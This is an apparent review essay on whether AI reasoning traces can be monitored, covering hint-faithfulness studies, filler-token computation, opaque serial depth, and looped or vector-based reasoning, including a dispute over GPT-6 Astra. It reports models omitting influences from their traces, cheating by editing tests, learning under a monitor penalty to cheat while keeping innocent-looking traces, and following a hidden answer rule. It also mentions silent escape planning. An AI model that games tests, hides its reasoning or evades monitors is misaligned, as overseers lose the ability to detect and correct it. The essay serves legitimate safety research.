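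Some decisions form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, a probe could predict the decision only about as well as a classifier that saw just the text. The probe's score was 0.64 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.976 at the end. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe placed after the reasoning may pick up what the model has just written, so agreement at that point does little to show whether the model decided before writing it.

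### Bias without a false statement

A trace can leave out an influence even if the model did reason its way to the answer. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to mention next or which objection to pursue. A hint can slightly tilt each choice. The finished trace may then contain only plausible steps, so a reader looking for a gap in the logic won't find one.

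*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) gives an example with no planted hint. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly compared their hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. Either trace might seem sound on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the inconsistency. Such cases can be rare. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on was 0.04%.

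How serious this is depends on what people use traces for. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers on AI and found that about a quarter of them treated traces as a way of interpreting models. The share was higher among papers on medical AI, at 16 of 42. A trace could badly mislead a doctor who wants to know whether a model relied on an irrelevant detail. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because nobody should expect a step-by-step account to include a network's whole computation. The hint results are compatible with both positions. An incomplete trace may still be accurate about the steps it contains, but a doctor would need to know what it left out.

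### When the model has to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reason in its trace. A hard enough task requires it, because the model needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. The model may also do it on easier tasks, out of a tendency that training could remove. Most hint experiments test only this tendency, since a model can copy an answer from a hint, such as a professor's remark, without writing any reasoning.

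Emmons and colleagues made a similar distinction in a 2025 study of Gemini models, separate from their work on readability scores. A trace can serve as an explanation, which justifies after the fact an answer the model could have reached without it, or as computation, which the model needs to reach the answer. They predicted that models would leave simple hints out of the trace but show their work on hints they had to decode.

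In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) repeated their experiment on 11 models. In one complex hint, A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, and the correct answer is the letter for (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it would have chosen that answer with no hint. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out how they decoded it. This matches what Emmons and colleagues had found. But the test used only 60 questions for each model, and Dhoot acknowledges that models may have been unable or unwilling to decode the complex hints.

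METR ran a much larger test on two Claude models and Qwen3 235B. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the models couldn't solve or easily guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In 21,272 attempts, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model had worked it out.

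This standard is looser than Anthropic's, as one of METR's invented examples shows. The clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In the trace, a dream tells the model to multiply 8 by 2, and the model then adds 7 to the 16 and answers 23. There was no dream, so the explanation is false, but the trace accurately records the computation, and anyone reading it would see that the model hadn't solved the original problem.

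METR also had o3 read each trace, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used a clue, and did almost as well when the clues were so easy that the model needed no trace. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest attempts. If models used a clue in only one attempt in 1,000, that rate would produce about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR had prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

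The argument from necessity has limits that these experiments can't test. A model may have to write down the arithmetic behind a harmful plan but not what the result is for. It may also need the trace but use words in senses that an outsider can't decode, as o3 partly did. And as models improve, fewer tasks require a written trace. In Dhoot's tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply several-digit numbers without one, though most of the other models couldn't.

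### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests how well a monitor can use a trace to predict things that the researchers can check independently. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of this sort, in three groups:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it affected the answer.
- **Process.** The problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of two theorems, and the monitor has to identify which the model used.
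- **Outcome.** The monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

In its basic form, OpenAI's score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. Reading the trace worked much better than reading only the actions and answers in nearly every setting, though monitoring worked poorly on a test of whether the model was flattering the user. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* describes an earlier OpenAI experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in which GPT-4o caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the trace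 and 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

OpenAI found that monitoring improved when it turned up a model's reasoning effort, which made the model reason for longer. Anthropic found that traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. These findings may not conflict, because Anthropic compared traces whose length was left to the model, and harder questions may have produced traces that were both longer and less faithful. Gema and colleagues found that more effort made the GPT-OSS models record their decisions more often, but they didn't see the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the benefit may depend on the model.

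OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for a long time is easier to monitor than a similarly capable large model that reasons briefly. The small model takes more computation, and OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". Asking a model afterwards whether it had used a hint also helped with monitoring. The trace the model wrote before answering that question was more useful to the monitor than the answer.

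Chance can distort these scores, as it can in the hint experiment. OpenAI had reported that monitorability seemed to fall late in one training run, in a test where a hint tempts the model to give wrong answers on purpose. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. By then the hint had little effect, and the monitor was losing points for not flagging wrong answers as sabotage when many of them were ordinary mistakes.

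Guan and colleagues also explain why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is then incomplete, but any monitor that can compute 2 × 2 can still follow it.

### Training a trace to look good

Monitoring would be much less useful if a model could rewrite its trace to suit the reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their traces. None of them followed the instructions more than about 15% of the time, and they did worse when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI took this as a sign that models at the time couldn't easily hide their reasoning on purpose. But the test measured only whether models could follow style rules, which is a proxy for whether they could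 conceal a plan, and OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its trace.

Training can change a trace even when instructions can't. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues mentioned earlier, a model lost reward whenever GPT-4o flagged its trace. The model could cheat by editing the tests, and GPT-4o saw only the trace. GPT-4o caught nearly all of the cheating by a model trained without this penalty. The penalised model cheated less, but still often, and GPT-4o caught almost none of its cheating.

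This happens because an honest solution and a cheat with an innocent-looking trace receive the same reward, and the cheat is often easier to find. Writing "let's skip the tests" normally makes a model more likely to skip them, which is why the plan appears in the trace. The penalty lowers the reward when the model writes the plan down, so training favours attempts in which it cheats without doing so, which is possible if the cheat is simple enough.

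Early in training, the penalty produced more honest solutions and no extra cheating, but it is hard to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could see when this changed because they had an independent way to detect edited tests. A developer without one would see fewer and fewer flagged traces and might conclude that the model had become honest. A monitor with access to the model's actions as well would have caught these cheats, but it might miss subtler ones.

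The penalised model's plain English is less informative than o3's odd remark about "watchers", which at least shows that o3's reasoning took into account who might check its work. Smoother prose is therefore no reason to trust a trace more. Baker and colleagues suggest trying several monitors instead. If one monitor can predict the model's behaviour from a trace and another can't, the trace contains the information but the second monitor can't read it. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing or in a form that none of them can read.

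## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

A model that answers immediately has to do all its work in one forward pass, which has the same number of layers for every question. If a question takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write some of them down or guess. We can't tell which questions these are by counting the layers, because a computer can do many tasks in parallel that people do one step at a time.

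### What a fixed number of layers can compute

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that every problem an ordinary transformer can solve by answering at once belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The circuits may get wider for longer inputs, within limits, and some of their gates take a majority vote among any number of inputs. Such circuits can add, multiply or sort numbers of any length.

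Writing down steps lets a transformer compute more, and how much more depends on the number of steps. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that an idealised transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through a shuffle of any length, which fixed-depth circuits probably can't do. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem in the class P, which covers most practical algorithms.

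These are theorems, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Most specialists expect the two classes to differ, but if they turned out to be equal, a transformer would never strictly need to write its steps down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a standard kind of planning problem in which actions have uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve it.

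The theorems also describe what happens to a fixed model as its inputs grow without limit. We can't use them to determine whether a particular 80-layer model can multiply two four-digit numbers without writing down intermediate steps, or whether it would learn to do so in training.

### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt describes nine boxes, A to I, each containing a slip that names another box. The model has to start at A, follow eight slips and say where it ends up. The chain is

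A → F → C → H → B → G → D → I → E

but the prompt lists the boxes in alphabetical order, so the model has to look up each link.

The obvious method is to follow one slip per layer. The first layer finds F, the second finds C, and the eighth finds E. A chain of 100 slips would take 100 layers, which is more than many models have.

A faster method works on every box at once. In the first layer, the model works out where two steps lead from each box: A to C, C to B, B to D and D to E. The second layer joins these jumps in pairs, giving four-step jumps from A to B and from B to E. The third layer joins those two into an eight-step jump from A to E. Each layer doubles the length of the jumps, so a chain of k slips takes about log₂ k layers. Eight slips take three layers, 100 take seven and 1,000 take ten.

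Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same pairing for sums. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but if enough of them happen at once, only ten have to happen one after another.

An ordinary transformer can't always use this shortcut directly, because at each position it can use only what comes before. If A's entry comes before F's, the model can't look up F's slip at A's position. Repeating the list in the prompt partly solves this, because the model can use everything in the first copy when it processes the second, and the results from the second when it processes a third. This may be one reason repeating a question helps some models.

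A model's layers therefore don't correspond one-to-one with steps of reasoning. A single layer can join hundreds of steps if earlier layers have prepared them, and a step that seems simple to a person, such as recalling the atomic number of tungsten, may take several layers.

With this shortcut, the model has to process every box, including those that A's chain never reaches. That takes little computation for nine boxes, but the equivalent for chess would be a table of where every possible position leads, which no computer could store. Tasks like chess seem to need their steps done in order, because nobody can prepare the later steps without knowing how the earlier ones turned out.

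### Dots in place of reasoning

Each token gives the model another column of activations in which to do parallel work, so even a token with no content could be useful. Early tests found no such benefit. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) had models write text such as "a b c d e" before solving a maths problem. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better than when they answered directly.

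Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether a transformer could learn to use filler tokens. They trained small models on two artificial tasks. One was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, in arithmetic that wraps around at ten. The other was to look for pairs that add up to zero in an encoded list whose key came only at the end, so the model couldn't do the work while it was reading. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the models solved problems they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately.

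These tasks suit dots well because a list of 12 items contains 220 possible triples, and each can be checked independently, so the model can divide the checks among the dots. But the models had difficulty learning to do this. They needed training examples in which the reasoning was already split into independent parts, and ordinary text rarely contains such examples.

Dots do very little for a task whose steps depend on each other. The model can build on a written result in its next pass, but a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it carries nothing back to the first layer. Dots also barely increase serial depth, the longest chain of operations in one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that for Google's Gemma 3 27B this is at most 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Adding 1,000 dots to a 1,000-token prompt doubles T and raises the limit by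 20, or less than 0.2%.

Merrill and Sabharwal later found that, with enough padding of this kind, an idealised transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites this work along with experiments on "pause" tokens, which developers add to a model's vocabulary to let it do more computation before it answers.

### Filler tokens in current models

By late 2025, models could use filler without any special training. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, found that recent Gemini and Claude models did better on maths and on questions that chain facts when the prompt contained filler tokens, and that repeating the question also helped. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

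Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the model had to answer without a trace, either directly or after the numbers 1 to 100. Some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, filler |
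|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers couldn't insert the filler into that model's response themselves, which they warn may have affected which attempts they compared.

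Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, since the choice of filler matters too. Random numbers or the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when the prompt had no solved examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. Lists of animals and colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero because the model began to ramble instead of giving short answers. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from receiving information from anything before them, including the question. The filler still helped with multiplication, so at least part of the gain there did not come from working on the problem.

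Brauer and colleagues have better evidence that models can use filler to work on a question. They tested the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on several kinds of question, including "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" To answer, the model has to calculate 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on questions like this from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of the tasks, as one would expect if the models were using it to work on the question.

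They also copied the activations at the dots from one question into another. On questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", the model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of pairs, and that answer became more likely in general. The dots were identical in both questions, so the difference must have been in the activations.

The dots seem to have given the model more positions to work with in one forward pass, without adding layers. The calculation's steps have to happen in order, but DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, and four small sums probably don't need all of them. Without dots, the model did most of this work at the position where it answered. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers, but across many positions. When the model wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

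Accuracy improved less on questions that required chaining facts. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall a name and then give one of its letters, such as the last letter of Haryana's capital, Chandigarh, its accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. When it had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. On the sums it got wrong, the activations usually contained both numbers but not their sum.

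Filler could in principle support reasoning that the model is meant to hide. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, it did this for 44.5% of the odd products, compared with 33.5% without it, and its multiplication stayed as accurate. The hidden task was very easy, because a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit, yet the model still failed at it more than half the time. Filler did not significantly improve performance on two harder rules. They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, by imitation and by reinforcement learning, but neither method produced a benefit that lasted beyond training.

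### How long a task can a model do without a trace?

One way to measure progress is by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model gets it right half the time. *Think Fast* (2026), by Gould, Ward and colleagues, measured time horizons for models answering without a reasoning trace. It estimated GPT-5.5's at 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under a minute to about an hour. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

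*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the tests on OpenAI's newest model and put its horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for maths alone, but noted that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. If these estimates are right, Astra reached in 2026 roughly the horizon forecast for around 2030.

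The range for Astra depends heavily on what is assumed about hard tasks. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 task sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting a curve to the short-answer results gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would get all of them wrong, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

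A commenter objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros, and that Astra might well get half of the two-to-four-hour tasks right. He would say only that its horizon is probably "somewhere north of 8 minutes". One of the researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it was reasonable to expect failures on longer ones. That is a good reason to expect some low scores, but not ten zeros. The lower end of the range is much better supported than the upper end.

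Comparing the two models on the same tasks avoids this problem. These are their scores without a trace, in percent:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Following pointers | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra followed chains of up to ten pointers without a mistake. A ten-pointer chain would take ten layers at one link per layer, or four with the pairing method, and we can't tell from the scores which method it used. Scores on Sudoku and KenKen, where each deduction tends to depend on earlier ones, improved much less. Filler still helped Astra on some tests. Counting to 500 raised its competition maths score by about 12 points, but counting to 10 lowered its score on a test about strategic scheming by 14 points.

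How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps the model does in a row. Among the sets of tasks with usable estimates, Astra's longest horizon was about two and a half hours, for spotting sabotage in another agent's actions. A person may spend most of that time reading, which a transformer does in parallel. Astra's horizon on KenKen was about 15 seconds.

For this reason, "15 to 40 minutes" doesn't mean that Astra can silently plan for that long. Another commenter worried that even four minutes would be enough for a person to consider escaping and to think of harmless-looking first steps. A model might not need a long chain of reasoning to do the same. It might recall a plan or recognise an opportunity in very few steps, so the puzzle scores offer little reassurance here.

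### Bounding hidden computation from the architecture

A bound calculated from a model's design would apply to every task, not just the ones someone chose to test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose such a bound, called opaque serial depth. They treat the whole computation, including every token the model writes, as one large circuit of simple operations, and mark the points that a person can interpret, such as the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that avoids all the marked points.

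Redwood Research published a version of this measure in 2026 that specifies which points may count as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce ordinary human material at that point, such as text or code. Developers must not have added new outputs without human meanings, and they must not have retrained the model to use its words as a container for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the approximation

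depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers an activation contains, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers, activations of 8,000 numbers and a text of 100,000 tokens has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

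The 6,880 steps are elementary operations such as additions, not steps of reasoning. Summing 8,000 numbers takes 13 of them in a row. The figure is more useful for comparing designs. Doubling the number of layers doubles it, while doubling the length of the text adds only about 1%. Passing activations back to the first layer multiplies the figure by the number of times the model does so, and looping layers also raises it.

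The bound limits how far a computation can run before it has to pass through a written token. If the 80-layer model writes 10,000 tokens, its longest chain of operations can run to nearly 69 million, but no more than 6,880 operations in a row can happen without passing through the text. Developers can calculate the bound before they train a model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that calculates it in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher than those from careful calculation by hand.

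The guarantee doesn't ensure that anyone can understand the text. Redwood deliberately ignores what ordinary training does to a trace, so it treats "disclaim disclaim illusions" as interpretable, just like plain English. Even when a chain of operations has to pass through the trace, it may leave only a word that misleads a reader.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of text, and passes activations from one revision to the next alongside the words. Redwood doesn't count those activations as interpretable, so it gives the model a high depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that the model keeps most of the transparency of a written trace, partly because researchers can often work out what the activations represent. The depth calculation can't settle this disagreement, because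 its result depends on whether the activations count as interpretable.

A model can become more capable without getting deeper. A shallow circuit can do a great deal of work in parallel, as the pointer example shows on a small scale, and a model can learn to use the same depth better. Redwood quotes Pachocki as saying the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is correct, much of the progress since GPT-4 in answering without a trace must have come from something other than extra depth, and a bound on depth would have been little help in predicting it.

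## What changes when a model is built to reason in vectors instead of words?

In an ordinary transformer, only a written token can carry a result back to the first layer. Developers can ease this restriction by letting the model process its activations for longer before it writes a token, or remove it by letting the model keep reasoning without writing any. People often call both designs "neuralese", although they hide very different amounts of reasoning.

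### Where the word comes from

The term "neuralese" goes back to *Translating Neuralese* by Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), a paper about small neural networks that cooperated in games. In one game, two networks each drove a car without seeing the other's. They could send each other lists of numbers, and they learned to send useful ones because training rewarded them for getting through without crashing. People couldn't read these messages.

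Nobody had a set of messages with English translations to learn from, so the researchers compared effects instead. They treated a vector and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to believe the same things about the world. In simplified notation, the best translation of a vector z is the phrase w that minimises

E[ D_KL( b_z ‖ b_w ) ]

where b_z is what a listener believes after receiving z, and b_w is what it believes after hearing w. Suppose a certain vector makes the listener 90% sure that the other car will turn left. "I'm turning left" would have nearly the same effect, so it is a good translation. The method works well when someone can list the situations a message might be about, as in a game with two cars. It would be much harder to apply to a model halfway through a proof.

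*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, gave the word "neuralese" its current meaning. In the story, a company's models stop relying on written scratchpads and start passing vectors back to themselves, which lets them think without anyone noticing what they are thinking about.

### Feeding vectors back, or looping the layers

In a feedback design, the activation from the top of the network becomes the input to the next forward pass, in place of a word. The model can repeat this hundreds of times before it writes anything. In a looped design, also called "recurrent depth", the activations go through some of the layers several times within one forward pass, which still ends with a written token.

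Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author worked on *AI 2027*, gives a simple example of looping. A network has four layers, and its activations normally pass through each of them once. Now suppose that layer 3 sends its output back to layer 2, so that the middle two layers run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The activations pass through eight layers, so the depth is eight, although the network stores only four layers. In general, if *a* layers come before the loop, *m* layers run *r* times, and *b* layers come after the loop, the depth is *a* + *r*·*m* + *b*, which here is 1 + 3·2 + 1 = 8.

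Suppose two models each have 100 layers and run for 1,000 token positions. The first loops its whole stack twice, so it runs through 200 layers between one word and the next and leaves a trace of 1,000 words. The second feeds its vectors back as input, so it can run through 100,000 layers in a row without leaving any written trace.

Some designs combine words and vectors. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes the "full-bandwidth transformer" from August 2026, which writes a token at every step but also passes the activation that produced the token to the next step. A reader would see text for every step, but the model could carry forward information that never appeared in that text.

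### Coconut: replacing written steps with vectors

The best-known feedback model is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a set of problems with written solutions. One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Training on a problem like this goes through several stages:

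1. The model learns to write the whole solution: 3 × 3 = 9, then 9 × 60 = 540, then the answer.
2. The researchers delete the first step and put two vectors in its place. Each vector is the top activation from the position before it, fed straight back in as input. The model still has to write the remaining step and the answer.
3. They replace the next step in the same way, and continue until only vectors stand between the question and the answer.

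Training scores only the text that remains, so the vectors have no set targets and need only help the model produce what comes next. No word is sampled at these positions, as it would be in a written trace, so the gradient can flow back through the vectors and adjust them directly. A vector can therefore fall halfway between two words or correspond to no word.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on grade-school maths and on ProsQA, a logic test they designed. ProsQA gives the model a tangle of rules about invented categories, such as "every lempus is a grimpus", and asks which of two categories a character belongs to. The results, in percent correct, were:

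| Method | Maths | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same training stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |

On maths, Coconut used about a third as many tokens as the model that wrote out its steps, but it got fewer answers right. On ProsQA, it did much better than that model. The researchers suggested this was because one vector can hold several branches of a search at once, whereas a model that writes has to pick one rule to follow and may pick one that leads nowhere.

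They had some evidence for this. When they translated Coconut's first vector for the sprint problem into words, the most likely results included "9" and "180", which are the first steps of two correct solutions (3 × 3 = 9 and 3 × 60 = 180). On ProsQA, they made the model switch back to words after one or two vectors and measured how likely it was to write each possible next category. The probability was spread over several branches at first, then concentrated on fewer. The model was also better at rejecting a wrong branch when that branch was close to its dead end, as one would expect if it were searching ahead.

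*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that such a search is possible. A transformer with only two layers can work out whether one point in a network is reachable from another if its vector holds a mixture of all the points reached so far. It needs at most as many vectors as the network's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between points. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes words takes about n² steps for n points, though a faster one may exist.

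But the pause-token results in the table are a serious problem for this explanation. Like rows of dots, pause tokens carry no result back to the first layer, yet the model that used them did almost as well as Coconut on ProsQA. The gradual training and the extra positions therefore account for nearly all of the gain on the test where searching several branches was supposed to matter most. A spread of probabilities isn't strong evidence either, because an ordinary model also has one before it picks a word. The fed-back vectors seem to have helped with maths, where Coconut scored ten points higher than the pause-token model.

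Later results were also mixed. CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains the same model to solve problems with and without written steps, and pushes its activations in the two cases to be similar. At GPT-2's size, it did about as well as written steps on grade-school maths. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that altering Coconut's vectors barely changed its answers, while similar changes to written steps had a much larger effect. It also found that Coconut tended to learn shortcuts from flaws in the training data. SCOPE's raw vectors hardly worked beyond a depth of two. Vectors fed back into the model can clearly carry some useful information, but these experiments don't show that they work better than a written trace on hard problems.

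### Looped models

Looping has worked better at larger sizes. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end. On every round, the loop receives its own previous output and the output of the first two layers, so information about the question remains available.

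During training, the number of rounds varied at random around an average of 32. The gradient went back through only the last eight rounds, which saved memory. Users can choose the number of rounds when they run the finished model. The network stores only eight layers, but its depth is 2 + 32·4 + 2 = 132 layers with 32 rounds and 260 with 64. Huginn can also stop early when another round would barely change its prediction for the next word.

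According to Raschka, Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off after about eight rounds, while its scores on grade-school maths and programming improved with more. The training needed no special examples of how to use the extra rounds. Huginn can still write an ordinary reasoning trace, so "latent reasoning" in the paper's title refers to computation it does in addition to any written reasoning.

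Newer models use fewer rounds. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. Nanbeige's developers found that a third round brought only a small improvement, slowed training and made it less stable.

Looping mainly saves memory, because the network stores each repeated layer only once. It doesn't save computation compared with an equally deep model, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much work as running 44 different ones. In one set of experiments that Raschka summarises, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step maths.

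SMELT, a September 2026 paper, compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and about the same computation per token. The looped models needed roughly 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, cites savings of 50% to 90% without naming the studies behind them. Those figures are hard to reconcile with SMELT's and may come from comparisons that measured something else.

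### Attempts to read the vectors

If a looped model did ordinary reasoning silently, researchers might see the intermediate results appear from one round to the next. *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such results in Huginn while it did arithmetic. The researchers translated its activations into likely words after each layer and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked. They found little sign of a step-by-step calculation, but the translations depended heavily on the layer and the method used, so a different method might find more. Extra rounds improved Huginn's arithmetic only slightly, and it still did far worse than models that wrote out their steps.

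Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's activations over many rounds. At some tokens, the activations settled on one point. At others, including numbers in maths questions, they circled in a regular orbit, though nobody has shown what these orbits compute. At a few, they drifted steadily in one direction, which might help the model count its rounds.

Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) had more success with CODI. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, they used standard methods to find the intermediate results of short calculations in some of its vectors. This is encouraging, but CODI was about the easiest case they could have chosen. It learned from written solutions to school problems, so they knew which numbers to look for. A model that learned to reason in vectors without such solutions might not have any intermediate results that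 a person would recognise.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. An unnamed person who knew about Astra's development told the publication that the technique had improved the model but also meant that less of its thinking would be visible. The report added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

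Hashim reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He mainly worried that OpenAI would scale up the technique until a model did nearly all its reasoning in activations. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told followers that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Researchers at OpenAI had themselves warned about this kind of change. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper with Korbak and others that urged developers to preserve readable traces. Later that year, Korbak's *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) listed a shift towards reasoning in vectors as one of four threats to monitoring.

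Pachocki replied within hours that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that trace monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI staff firmly denied that Astra reasons in neuralese.

Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra has loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that twice as many ordinary layers would fit the same statement. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much looping Astra uses, which nearly confirms that it loops. OpenAI has said it will share more about the design. It updated Astra's system card several times in September, most recently on the 29th, but none of the changes it listed are about the architecture.

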